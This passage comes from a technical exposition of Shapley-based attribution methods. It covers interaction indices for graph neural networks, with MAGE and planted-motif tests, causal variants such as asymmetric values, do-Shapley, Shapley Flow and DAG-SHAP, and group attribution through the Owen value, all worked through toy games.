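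In the product game, the derivative for nodes 1 and 3 is 0 when node 2 is absent and 6 when it is present. An index therefore has to summarise several derivatives in one number per pair, much as the Shapley value summarises marginal contributions.

### Efficiency across nodes and pairs

For an index $I$ of order $k$, efficiency covers groups of every size up to $k$:

$$\sum_{1 \le |S| \le k} I_S(v) = v(N).$$

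The nodes' Shapley values already add up to $v(N)$. If these values stayed the same when pairs are also scored, the pair scores would have to sum to 0, so the nodes' scores generally have to change.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the other three axioms to groups of players. Linearity is unchanged. A group that contains a null player gets a score of 0, and two groups get equal scores if they differ only by swapping one player for an interchangeable one.

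At order 2, these axioms do not determine the scores even in the product game. Symmetry gives all nodes the same score $e$ and all pairs the same score $p$, and efficiency requires $3e + 3p = 6$. One solution is $e = 2$ and $p = 0$, which repeats the Shapley values and gives every interaction a score of zero. Others are $e = 0$ with $p = 2$, and $e = -1$ with $p = 3$. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) lists the extra condition used to define each of the main indices.

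The ends game leaves the same freedom, although giving all the credit to the pair seems natural here. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue that a pure interaction between two features should give no credit to either feature alone. Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients to its own attributions, does not meet this condition. In the model $6x_1x_3$, it gives 3 to the pair and 1.5 to each feature.

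### The Shapley–Taylor index

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) turned this idea into an axiom called interaction distribution. In a unanimity game $u_T$, any group strictly inside $T$ with fewer than $k$ members must get 0. Only groups of exactly $k$ members may receive credit for the effects of larger groups.

With this axiom, the earlier uniqueness proof works again. In $u_T$, a group with a member outside $T$ gets 0 because that member is a null player. If $T$ has at most $k$ members, the only group left is $T$ itself, which gets 1 by efficiency. If $T$ is larger, the groups of size $k$ inside it get equal shares by symmetry. Linearity then gives the score in any game:

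$$I_S(v) = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } |S| < k, \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} m(T) \Big/ \tbinom{|T|}{k} & \text{if } |S| = k. \end{cases}$$

Order 1 gives the Shapley value, and order $n$ gives the dividends. The name comes from the Taylor series, because the scores of groups smaller than $k$ are derivatives at the empty coalition and the groups of size $k$ share the remainder.

At order 2, the pair {1,3} gets the whole 6 in the ends game, and everything else gets 0. In the product game, the dividend of 6 belongs to the set of all three nodes, so each of its three pairs gets 2 and the single nodes get 0.

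Averaging over all orders of arrival gives the same numbers. In each order, the pair gets its discrete derivative at the set of players who arrive before both members. For {1,3} in the product game, this derivative is 6 if node 2 arrives first, which happens in a third of the orders, and 0 otherwise. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that efficiency holds within every order, so an average that weights orders unequally also preserves it. Using only the order 1, 2, 3 would give all 6 points in the product game to {2,3}, violating symmetry.

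Bui and colleagues prove that if each group's score is split equally among its members, each member's total is its Shapley value. In the product game, node 1 gets half of each of its two pair scores, for a total of 2. The index is therefore consistent with the Shapley value but more detailed.

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index to a network that scores the sentiment of film reviews. In a review containing the words "won't be disappointed", the interaction for the negation made up 78 per cent of the total change in the score. Scores for single words could not have shown that the effect came from the combination.

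Explanations of order 2 can still be the same for different games. In both the product game and the pairs game, each pair gets 2 and each node gets 0. Order 3 distinguishes the two games because the trio gets 6 in the product game and 0 in the pairs game. But for a molecule with 30 atoms, going from order 2 to order 3 increases the explanation from 465 numbers to 4,525.

### What the rival indices give up

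Tsai and colleagues object that interaction distribution gives the largest groups too much weight. In one of their examples, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person in a group adds 1, but each pair subtracts 0.2 because the two may not cooperate. A group of five produces 5 − 2 = 3, while all 11 produce 11 − 11 = 0.

The Shapley–Taylor index of order 2 gives each person 0 because nobody produces anything alone. Efficiency and symmetry then leave 0 for each of the 55 pairs. Faith-Shap, the paper's own index, gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.19, which is close to how the example works.

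Faith-Shap fits the scores by weighted least squares so that, for each coalition, the scores of all the nodes and pairs inside it add up to roughly the coalition's value. The fit is exact for the empty and full coalitions. Faith-Shap satisfies the efficiency, linearity, symmetry and null player axioms, but not interaction distribution.

In the product game, Faith-Shap gives each node −1 and each pair 3. These scores predict −1 for a single node and 1 for two nodes, where the true values are both 0. The Shapley–Taylor scores predict 0 and 2. Faith-Shap's total squared error over the coalitions is therefore 6, against 12 for Shapley–Taylor. However, Faith-Shap achieves this better fit by giving negative scores to nodes that never lower the output, which could easily mislead a user.

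The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens axiomatised in 1999, does not satisfy efficiency across orders. It scores a pair by how much one member's Shapley value changes when the other member is always present instead of always absent. In the product game, node 1's Shapley value is 3 if node 3 is always present and 0 if it is always absent, so the pair scores 3. The three nodes keep their Shapley values of 2 each and the three pairs score 3 each, so the total is 15 instead of 6.

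Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise this inflation. They also object that the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0 in a three-player majority game, which is worth 1 when at least two players are present. But the 0 has a clear meaning, because two players reinforce each other when the third is absent (a derivative of 1) and are redundant when it is present (−1), and the index weights the two cases equally. Shapley–Taylor gives the first case twice the weight of the second, so each pair gets 1/3. A user who wants to know how one feature changes another's credit may prefer the Shapley interaction index, while one who wants a breakdown of the prediction needs an index that satisfies efficiency.

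### The Myerson–Taylor index

None of these indices uses the edges of a graph, so Bui and colleagues defined the Myerson–Taylor index, which is the Shapley–Taylor index of the graph-restricted game. It equals the Myerson value at order 1 and the Shapley–Taylor index on a complete graph.

On the path 1–2–3, the restriction turns the ends game into the product game, so each pair gets a score of 2. In the pairs game, the dividend of {1,3} moves to all three nodes, which adds 2/3 to each pair's score. The table gives the scores for {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, in that order.

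| Index of order 2 | Product game | Ends game | Pairs game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 6, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Shapley interaction | (3, 3, 3) | (0, 6, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Faith-Shap | (3, 3, 3) | (0, 6, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Myerson–Taylor | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (2.67, 0.67, 2.67) |

In the ends game, the model combines only nodes 1 and 3, but a reader of the Myerson–Taylor index in the last row would conclude that nodes 1 and 2 interact just as strongly.

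Five axioms determine the index. For a model $f$ on a graph $G$, with $f(S)$ as the value of coalition $S$, they are:

1. Linearity: this axiom is the same as before.
2. Restricted null player: suppose that whenever node $i$ completes a connected coalition, it adds only its own value $f(\{i\})$ to the values of the parts it joins. It then gets $f(\{i\})$, and every larger group that contains it gets 0.
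3. Coalitional fairness: if two models differ only in the value of one connected coalition $T$, the scores of all equally large groups inside $T$ differ by the same amount.
4. Interaction distribution: in a unanimity game for a connected set $T$, groups strictly inside $T$ with fewer than $k$ members get 0.
5. Component efficiency: the scores of all groups inside a component of the graph add up to the value of that component.

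Node 2 is a null player in the ends game but not a restricted null player. It joins two parts worth 0 each into a coalition worth 6, so the second axiom does not force its scores to be 0.

As a formula, coalitional fairness requires, for models $f_1$ and $f_2$ and equally large groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ inside $T$,

$$I_{S_1}(f_1, G) - I_{S_1}(f_2, G) = I_{S_2}(f_1, G) - I_{S_2}(f_2, G).$$

Each side compares the same group under the two models. The formula printed by Bui and colleagues has $S_2$ instead of $S_1$ in the second term, but their proof uses the correct version. As printed, the formula would force all pairs in a connected graph to have equal scores in every game, and the pairs game is a counterexample.

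The uniqueness proof has three steps.

1. In a game that is worth 0 on every connected coalition, every node is a restricted null player and all scores are 0. By linearity, the values of disconnected coalitions never affect the scores, so we can work with the graph-restricted game.
2. This game is a weighted sum of unanimity games $u_T$ for connected sets $T$. In each one, the restricted null player axiom gives 0 to groups that reach outside $T$, and interaction distribution gives 0 to groups strictly inside $T$ with fewer than $k$ members.
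3. If $T$ has fewer than $k$ members, component efficiency gives it the whole 1. Otherwise only groups of size $k$ inside $T$ remain. We can build $u_T$ from a game worth 0 everywhere by raising the value of one coalition containing $T$ at a time. By coalitional fairness, the remaining groups' scores stay equal at each step, so they share the 1 equally. ∎

As with the Myerson value, component efficiency gives the wrong total when a network averages over separate parts. Computing the index still requires the network's output for connected fragments, including single atoms, and Muschalik and colleagues note that GNNs trained on whole molecules perform poorly on isolated fragments.

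### How MAGE searches for motifs

Bui and colleagues built the index into an explanation method called MAGE (Myerson-Taylor Structure-Aware Graph Explainer). It looks for motifs, which are small connected groups of nodes that strongly affect the prediction.

MAGE first estimates the order-2 scores from random orders of arrival (200 in the experiments) and stores them in a matrix $B$. The entry $B_{ij}$ is the score of the pair {i,j}, and $B_{ii}$ is node $i$'s own score. It then separates the positive entries, $B^+$, from the negative ones, $B^-$, and scores a group $S$ as

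$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{i \le j;\; i,j \in S} \left( \tau B^+_{ij} + (1-\tau) B^-_{ij} \right).$$

The user chooses $\tau$ between 0 and 1. At $\tau = 1$ only positive interactions count, while at $\tau = 0.5$ positive and negative ones have equal weight.

MAGE uses an integer-programming solver to find up to $m$ separate, connected motifs, with at most $M$ nodes in total, that maximise the sum of the absolute values of their scores. Because MAGE computes $B$ only once, it needed about 7,000 runs of the network per graph on one data set, compared with 333,000 for SubgraphX, which recomputes Shapley values for each candidate.

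Suppose MAGE may choose one motif of two nodes in the ends game. It can return {1,2} or {2,3}, which both score 2, but not {1,3}, because no edge joins those nodes. If the motif may have three nodes, MAGE returns the whole path, which scores 6. If Shapley–Taylor scores replaced $B$ and the motif did not have to be connected, the two-node search would return {1,3} with a score of 6.

Using absolute values lets MAGE find motifs that count against the prediction. Bui and colleagues inserted a ring of five nodes into a graph that a network had classified by its 3×3 grid. At $\tau = 1$ they recovered only the grid, and at $\tau = 0.5$ they also recovered the ring, which pushed the network towards the other class. At this setting, however, a motif with interactions of 3 and −3 scores 0, so the search could pass over it. The accuracy tests all used $\tau = 1$, so they did not measure how reliably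 MAGE finds negative motifs.

### Tests on planted motifs

The main tests used graphs where the right answer was supposedly known. In BA-2Motifs, each graph is a random base graph with either a "house" or a five-node ring attached, and the attached motif determines the label. In BA-HouseGrid, the motif is a house or a 3×3 grid. The F1 score measures the overlap between the nodes a method selects and the motif's nodes, with 1 for a perfect match.

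To test the index itself, Bui and colleagues kept the search and replaced the Myerson–Taylor scores with Shapley–Taylor scores. They also ran both versions without requiring connected motifs.

| Scores | Connected motifs required | F1, BA-2Motifs | F1, BA-HouseGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | no | 0.699 | 0.634 |
| Shapley–Taylor | yes | 0.709 | 0.636 |
| Myerson–Taylor | no | 0.854 | 0.819 |
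| Myerson–Taylor | yes | 0.858 | 0.832 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the index, and requiring connected motifs adds at most 0.013. As with the Shapley and Myerson values, the two indices would give identical scores if the output for a disconnected graph always equalled the sum of the outputs for its connected parts. The gap therefore shows that these networks' outputs don't always follow this rule, and that replacing the outputs for disconnected graphs with sums makes the planted motif easier to find.

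Raising the order also helps. On BA-2Motifs, order-3 Shapley–Taylor scores, which don't use the graph's edges in the index, reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for Myerson–Taylor at order 2. Myerson–Taylor at order 3 reached 0.96. The main advantage of using the graph may be that it reduces computation, since at order 3 Shapley–Taylor needed 343,000 runs and Myerson–Taylor needed 25,000.

MAGE had the highest F1 score on all four single-motif data sets when the network was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard type of GNN. The paper's summary of these results is unreliable. It gives the average gain over the best competing method as 59.29 per cent in one place and 58.64 per cent in another, but the four gains in its table average 51 per cent. One set of digit images accounts for more than half of that average.

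GStarX did badly in the same tests, with an F1 of 0.180 on BA-2Motifs and 0.267 on BA-HouseGrid, against 0.858 and 0.832 for MAGE. The graphs in BA-2Motifs have 25 nodes on average and the motifs have five, so choosing five nodes at random would score about 0.2. GStarX also did no better than chance at recovering the chemical groups in a set of mutagenic molecules. But on two sets of sentences without planted answers, it came second to MAGE on ordinary fidelity, which measures how the prediction changes when the selected words are removed or when only they are kept.

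These results are at most weak evidence against the HN value. GStarX scores single nodes, and its small samples of nodes can easily miss part of a motif. MAGE differs from GStarX in its index, its use of pairs and its search, and no experiment changed only one of these.

Planted motifs can show whether a method finds a connected structure that the designers put there, but not whether an axiom divides credit correctly, because every planted motif is connected and any rule that favours connected groups has an advantage. The network may also use only part of a motif. For example, it could recognise a house by the triangle in its roof, in which case a faithful explanation would select three nodes and lose points for omitting the other two. The tests also gave each method the correct number of motifs and nodes, which a user would not normally know.

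A network that combines distant parts of a graph would be a harder test of the graph restriction. The BA-HouseAndGrid data set comes close to this, because a graph belongs to the positive class only if it contains both a house and a grid. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, MAGE scored 0.998 at recovering the motifs for one type of network but only 0.675 for the GCN. Bui and colleagues did not compare the two indices on this data set.

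One test compared the indices' predictions with the model's output instead of a planted answer. It used 50 photographs, each cut into 49 patches, with adjacent patches connected. Each index was used to predict how an image classifier's output would change when only a certain group of patches was present, or when that group was absent. Myerson–Taylor had the smallest error in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, where the group was absent and the classifier was a vision transformer, its error was 0.075, compared with 0.064 for the Myerson value, which has no scores for pairs.

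## Inputs linked by cause and effect

In the graphs so far, the nodes and edges were part of the input, so every molecule had its own graph. A causal graph instead describes how the features get their values. Its nodes are features, such as the columns of a table, and an arrow from one to another means that changing the first would change the second. The same causal graph applies to every row of the table, and it usually isn't part of the model's input. Most of the methods below assume a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

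Suppose $x_1$ is a patient's dose of a drug and $x_2$ is the level of the drug in the blood. The dose determines the level, with units chosen so that $x_2 = x_1$. Both values are 0 for the average patient and 1 for the patient in question. A model returns $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, so there is a total of 1 to divide between the two inputs.

### Three answers for one chain

In the baseline version, only $x_2$ affects the output, so the attributions are (0, 1). They suit an engineer who wants to know which measurement the model uses.

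With a conditional value function, either feature reveals the other, so {1}, {2} and {1,2} are all worth 1, and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). These values describe how informative each feature is about the output.

A doctor choosing a dose instead wants to know how much of the output is due to the dose. If $x_1$ always enters the conditional game first, it adds 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the attributions are (1, 0).

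Symmetry matters only in the conditional game, where the two features are interchangeable and must receive equal shares. In the baseline game, $x_1$ is a null player. The case against symmetry is that the features are interchangeable as information but not as causes. Raising the dose raises the blood level, but filtering the drug out of the blood would not change the dose the patient took.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

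Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop symmetry and keep efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. They use the conditional value function and replace the plain average over orders of arrival with a weighted one:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}(v) = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\left( v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi) \right).$$

The weights $w(\pi)$ are non-negative and sum to 1, so these are the rules of the Weber set. Frye and colleagues add a way to choose the weights. They give zero weight to any order in which a known effect precedes its cause, and equal weight to the rest. In the chain, only the order $x_1, x_2$ remains, so the result is (1, 0).

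This is called the distal version because it favours root causes. A proximate version puts effects before causes and gives (0, 1) in the chain. The proximate version is riskier because it would still give the blood level all the credit if the model used the dose instead.

Frye and colleagues state that no other rules satisfy the three remaining axioms. This is too strong, because every rule in the Harsanyi set satisfies them, including those that no distribution over orders can produce. The claim becomes true if we also require that no attribution be negative when no player ever lowers a coalition's value by joining it.

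The method works even when only part of the causal order is known. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race ahead of the eight other features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders, and averaged the attributions over the data. Sex had a relatively small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, equivalent to about 3 per cent of the model's accuracy. Their explanation is that sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which the model uses.

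The experiment had no correct answer to compare its results with. A feature at the front of the order also gets credit for the information it shares with later features, whether or not it causes them. Suppose that a hidden factor $h$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, and that $x_2 = 0.1x_1 + 0.9h$. The order $x_1, x_2$ is still correct and $x_1$ gets the full attribution of 1, although raising $x_1$ by 1 would raise the output by only 0.1.

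### Intervening on features

One remedy is to change the value function. To intervene on a feature is to set its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it but its effects still respond. Causal researchers write this as "do", and the game becomes

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\right] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Heskes and colleagues, uses this game to explain a model's prediction. The do-Shapley value, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces $f(X)$ with the real outcome $Y$. It can also explain a model if $Y$ is taken to be the model's output.

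In the original chain, setting the dose to 1 raises the blood level to 1, which raises the output to 1. Setting the blood level to 1 directly also raises the output to 1, so the do-Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), as in the conditional version. If the model instead uses only the dose, the conditional version still gives (0.5, 0.5), but the do-Shapley values are (1, 0) because setting the blood level does not change the dose. In the example with the hidden factor, the do-Shapley values are (0.05, 0.95).

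A drawback of the equal split in the original chain is that a feature's share shrinks as the chain gets longer. If the chain had four identical features and the model read only the last, each would get 0.25. The first feature's share would have fallen from 0.5, although changing it would have the same effect as before.

These values are hard to estimate. Jung and colleagues' approach needs a separate formula for each coalition, up to $2^n$ in all, and trained models for the terms of each formula. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, instead train a single causal model, which learns to generate each feature from its causes and random noise. To compute $v(S)$, the method fixes the features in $S$, generates everything downstream of them many times and averages the outputs.

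This works only if the causal graph and the distribution of the data together determine the answer. In the example with the hidden factor they do not, because the data would look the same whether $x_1$ contributed 0.1 or 0.9 of $x_2$. Parafita and colleagues also assume that every combination of values has a positive probability, an assumption that an exact copy such as $x_2$ violates.

Skipping features whose effect the rest of the coalition already blocks saves computation. If every path from $x_i$ to the output passes through a feature in the coalition, adding $x_i$ does not change the coalition's value. In the chain $x_1 \to x_2 \to$ output, {1,2} therefore has the same value as {2}, and three evaluations are enough instead of four. On random graphs with up to 20 features, this made the calculation about ten times faster than evaluating every coalition afresh and twice as fast as storing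 past results. The gain was smaller in a single run with 100 features, where the time fell from 25 minutes 20 seconds with stored results to 21 minutes 14 seconds. There is no gain if every feature feeds directly into the output, as in many models.

Parafita and colleagues tested accuracy by generating data from a known causal process and comparing their estimates with values from the process itself, over 30 repetitions. Models that fitted the data better gave more accurate estimates, and a linear model did poorly. All the models had the correct causal graph, so the test does not show how much a wrong graph would matter.

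### Shapley Flow

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features. It adds the model's output to the graph as the last node, with an arrow from every feature the model receives. The chain then has three arrows: $x_1 \to x_2$, $x_2 \to f$ and $x_1 \to f$. The last arrow has no effect because the model ignores $x_1$.

A boundary divides the nodes into a data side $D$ and a model side $F$. Nodes without incoming arrows belong to $D$, the output belongs to $F$, and arrows cross only from $D$ to $F$. Everything in $F$ counts as the model. The chain has two boundaries, one with $D = \{x_1\}$ and one with $D = \{x_1, x_2\}$. Efficiency must hold across every cut, so for each boundary $B$ the arrows that cross it satisfy

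$$\sum_{e \in \mathrm{cut}(B)} \phi_B(e) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Boundary consistency requires an arrow that crosses two boundaries to have the same attribution under both:

$$\phi_{B_1}(e) = \phi_{B_2}(e) \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathrm{cut}(B_1) \cap \mathrm{cut}(B_2).$$

In the chain, $x_1 \to f$ gets 0, so $x_1 \to x_2$ gets 1 at the first boundary and $x_2 \to f$ gets 1 at the second. The attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the same prediction at different boundaries. However, adding up each feature's outgoing arrows gives (1, 1), which sums to twice the total.

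Boundary consistency is a stronger constraint when a feature affects the output by two routes. Suppose that the model returns $x_1x_2$, and that $x_1$ sends its new value first to $x_2$ and then to the output. If $x_2$ counts as part of the model, it updates immediately. The output then reaches 1 when $x_1 \to f$ delivers its value, so that arrow gets 1. If $x_2$ is on the data side, it may not yet have passed its new value to the output when $x_1 \to f$ delivers its own. In that case $x_1 \to f$ gets 0, and $x_2 \to f$ gets 1 because its value arrives last.

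Shapley Flow avoids the conflict by following each change all the way to the output before starting another. Two orders remain in this example, depending on which route goes first. Averaging over them gives every arrow 0.5, and the values of the arrows crossing each cut sum to 1.

Wang and colleagues prove that only this rule satisfies efficiency, boundary consistency, linearity and a null player axiom for arrows. They have no separate symmetry axiom, but their efficiency axiom already contains something like symmetry, because for games in which order matters they define the total as an average that weights every permitted order equally.

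Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on health records of 9,932 people with 18 measurements each. With linear models of survival, it had no error for direct or indirect effects. Marginal SHAP had no error for direct effects but an average error of 0.8 for indirect ones, and asymmetric values had errors of 1.5 for direct effects and 0.6 for indirect ones. The correct answers came from the same assumed graph that Shapley Flow used, and the order of updates makes no difference in a linear model. The result therefore confirms the calculation without showing that the graph is accurate, and Wang and colleagues call the graph an oversimplification.

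A non-linear model predicted the risk of death for a 40-year-old, compared with someone aged 35. Marginal SHAP assigned age 0.10, and asymmetric values, which also count age's effect through blood pressure, assigned it 0.16. Conditional SHAP assigned it −0.26, as if being older were protective. The person's serum magnesium was typical of someone older than 40, so conditioning on the true age after the magnesium level lowered the predicted risk.

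### DAG-SHAP

In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose DAG-SHAP, which gives each feature one number so that the numbers add up to the prediction. Summing the arrows in Shapley Flow does not achieve this. DAG-SHAP intervenes on one arrow at a time, so $x_2$ can be computed from the actual value of $x_1$ while the model still receives a background value of $x_1$. It averages each arrow's contribution over all orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it, then adds up the contributions of each feature's outgoing arrows.

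A feature gets credit only for what its causes have not already passed on to it. In the chain, intervening on $x_1 \to x_2$ already raises the output to 1, so $x_2 \to f$ adds nothing and the attribution is (1, 0).

Asymmetric values also give (1, 0) here, but the two methods differ when a cause interacts with its effect. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the model returns $x_1x_2$, and $x_2$ is $x_1$ times a random factor between 0 and 1 that averages 1/2. The input is (1, 1), and $x_1$ has a baseline of 0. The table shows what each arrow adds to the expected output.

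| Order of the arrows | $x_1 \to x_2$ | $x_1 \to f$ | $x_2 \to f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to x_2$, $x_1 \to f$, $x_2 \to f$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1 \to x_2$, $x_2 \to f$, $x_1 \to f$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1 \to f$, $x_1 \to x_2$, $x_2 \to f$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

DAG-SHAP gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. Asymmetric values give 1/2 to each, because $x_1$ must enter before $x_2$ and so never gets credit for what it adds when $x_2$ is already present.

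Another of their examples is less convincing. Here $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $x_2$ is $x_1$ plus a second such number, and the model returns the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. For the input (1, 2), they report (3/2, 1/2) for DAG-SHAP and (3/4, 5/4) for interventions on whole features, and they argue that $x_1$ deserves the larger share. But they start from an output of 0, while the average output is 1. Starting from 1, DAG-SHAP gives 1/2 to each feature, and interventions on whole features give (1/4, 3/4). Intervening on whole features still credits $x_2$ with part of what it inherited from $x_1$.

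Sun and colleagues compared each method with a benchmark, which they computed by splitting every cause into copies, one for each outgoing arrow, applying asymmetric causal values to the copies and adding up the results. On synthetic data with a neural network, the average error was 6.84 for DAG-SHAP, 19.80 for marginal SHAP, 58.75 for symmetric causal values and 78.92 for asymmetric ones. On census data, the error was 0.12 for DAG-SHAP and 0.21 for the next best method.

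These results are weak evidence that DAG-SHAP is more accurate, because the benchmark uses the same orders and interventions as DAG-SHAP once every copy has a single arrow. The two should therefore agree apart from estimation error. Sun and colleagues also left out Shapley Flow, arguing that it does not account for independent variation in features that have causes, but Wang and colleagues give each feature its own noise node to represent that variation.

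### How much of the causal graph must one know?

The methods need different amounts of causal knowledge. The table also includes the variant of the chain in which the model reads the dose.

| Method | Model reads $x_2$ | Model reads $x_1$ | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | none |
| Conditional Shapley | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | none |
| Asymmetric, causes first | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | a partial order |
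| do-Shapley | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | full graph, including any hidden common causes |
| Shapley Flow, outgoing arrows summed | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | full graph, with no hidden common causes |
| DAG-SHAP | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | full graph, with no hidden common causes |

Causal Shapley values require less causal information than do-Shapley values. To compute them in the software package *shapr* (2025), the user puts groups of features in causal order and states whether hidden common causes affect each group.

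Wang and colleagues defend the need for a full causal graph by arguing that other methods also make causal assumptions but don't state them. The baseline method, for example, treats the features as if none affected any other. This criticism is fair if the question is what would happen in the world, but finding out which inputs a model uses requires no causal assumptions.

A wrong causal graph can reverse an explanation. If an analyst believed that the blood level determined the dose, the last four methods in the table would give (0, 1) for the model that reads $x_2$, and the doctor would conclude that the dose doesn't matter. Each method would still satisfy its own axioms, and because the two features are always equal, no amount of data from such patients would reveal the mistake.

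## Inputs that come in groups

In the dose example, most of the methods give the dose and the blood level a total of 1 and differ only in how they split it. An analyst who doesn't know the causal graph can avoid choosing a split by treating the two features as one group and reporting only the total.

Correlated columns are one reason to group inputs. Another is that a single input may mean little alone. Credit is easier to interpret when it goes to a phrase rather than to the word "not", or to a region of a photograph rather than to one pixel. Grouping also reduces computation. Thirty features have about 1.07 billion coalitions, but six groups of those features, each treated as a single player, have only 64.

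In some fields the groups are obvious. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) takes its groups from knowledge of finance and insurance. A credit-scoring model may count late payments in several columns, one for each length of delay, and a car insurer may count past accidents separately by severity.

### Three ways to credit a group

Suppose the groups are {1,2} and {3}. The simplest method is to compute the ordinary Shapley values and add them up within each group. In the product game, the pair {1,2} then gets 2 + 2 = 4.

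The second method treats each group as a single player that is either wholly present or wholly absent. Game theorists call the result the quotient game. In the product game, neither group produces anything alone and together they produce 6, so each gets 3.

The third method is the Owen value, which first divides the total among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members.

| Method | Product game | Ends game | Pairs game |
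|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the members' Shapley values, for {1,2} and {3} | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Each group as a player, for {1,2} and {3} | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Owen value, for 1, 2 and 3 | (1.5, 1.5, 3) | (3, 0, 3) | (2, 2, 2) |

The first two methods differ in how they split a dividend. Summing gives a group one share for each member involved, while the quotient game gives it a single share however many members are involved. In the product game, the pair therefore gets two of three shares of the 6, or 4, under summing, and one of two shares, or 3, under the quotient game. The methods agree on any dividend that involves only one or two inputs, so the choice between them matters only when three or more inputs interact.

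A drawback of summing is that the result can depend on how the columns are laid out. Chen, Chen and Ye show this with a model that adds up points and converts the total into a probability of default. The late-payment group has two columns, one counting payments up to three months late and the other counting payments more than three months late. A third feature lies outside the group. The applicant has values of 0, 40 and 20, and either of the last two is enough to raise the probability from about 0 to about 1. The second and third features therefore get 1/2 each, so the late-payment group gets 1/2 in total.

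If the first column instead records all late payments, the values become 40, 40 and 20, although the information and the predictions are the same. Each column is now enough alone and gets 1/3, so the sum for late payments rises to 2/3. If the late payments form one player, they get 1/2 under both encodings. Chen, Chen and Ye prove that no invertible re-encoding within a group can change the credit the group gets as a player. Summed Integrated Gradients also do not change under linear re-encodings like this one, but they give the late payments 0.8, because late payments supply 80 of the model's 100 points.

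Treating groups as players has its own drawback, because each group's score also depends on how the other inputs are grouped. In the product game, player 3's credit rises from 2 to 3 when players 1 and 2 merge. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different partitions for this reason. They also note that a group can score highly either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually.

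### The Owen value and its axioms

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1977, averages each player's marginal contributions over the orders of arrival in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. With the groups {1,2} and {3}, this excludes the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. In the product game, the last player to arrive adds the whole 6. Player 3 is last in two of the four remaining orders, and players 1 and 2 are last in one each, so the attributions are (1.5, 1.5, 3).

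For a general formula, let the groups be $B_1, \dots, B_m$, let player $i$ belong to $B_k$, and let $b$ be the size of that group. For a set $R$ of other groups, let $Q_R$ contain all their members. The Owen value is

$$\omega_i(v) = \sum_{R \not\ni k} \; \sum_{T \subseteq B_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{|T|!\,(b-|T|-1)!}{b!} \left( v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T) \right).$$

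The first fraction is the Shapley weight for a game among the groups, and the second is the Shapley weight for a game within the group. In our example, player 1 can join the empty coalition, {2}, {3} or {2,3}, each with weight 1/4. Player 3 can join only the empty coalition or {1,2}, each with weight 1/2.

In each permitted order, the contributions of a group's members add up to what the whole group adds when it arrives. The members' Owen values therefore sum to the group's Shapley value in the quotient game, a result called the quotient-game property. Ordinary Shapley values lack this property. In the product game, for example, the sum of the pair's Shapley values differs from the pair's value in the quotient game (4 and 3).

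Owen's axioms keep efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom. Two weaker conditions replace symmetry:

- Symmetry within groups: two interchangeable players in the same group receive equal attributions.
- Symmetry between groups: two groups that are interchangeable in the quotient game receive equal totals.

The earlier uniqueness proof needs only one extra step. In the game $c\,u_T$, everyone outside $T$ gets 0. Suppose that $g$ groups contain members of $T$. These groups are interchangeable in the quotient game, so each gets a total of $c/g$. Within such a group, the members of $T$ are interchangeable and split this amount equally. Additivity extends the result to every game:

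$$\omega_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{g(T)\,|T \cap B_k|},$$

where $g(T)$ is the number of groups with members in $T$. ∎

Players 1 and 3 are interchangeable in the product game, yet they get 1.5 and 3. Naudot and colleagues attribute this failure of symmetry to the restriction on coalitions, which means that players in different groups join different coalitions. Anonymity still holds if a relabelling applies to the groups as well as the players.

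The unequal shares make sense if inputs 1 and 2 measure the same thing, but they are harder to defend if the output needs three separate sensors and two of them happen to be in the same box.

### Other two-stage values

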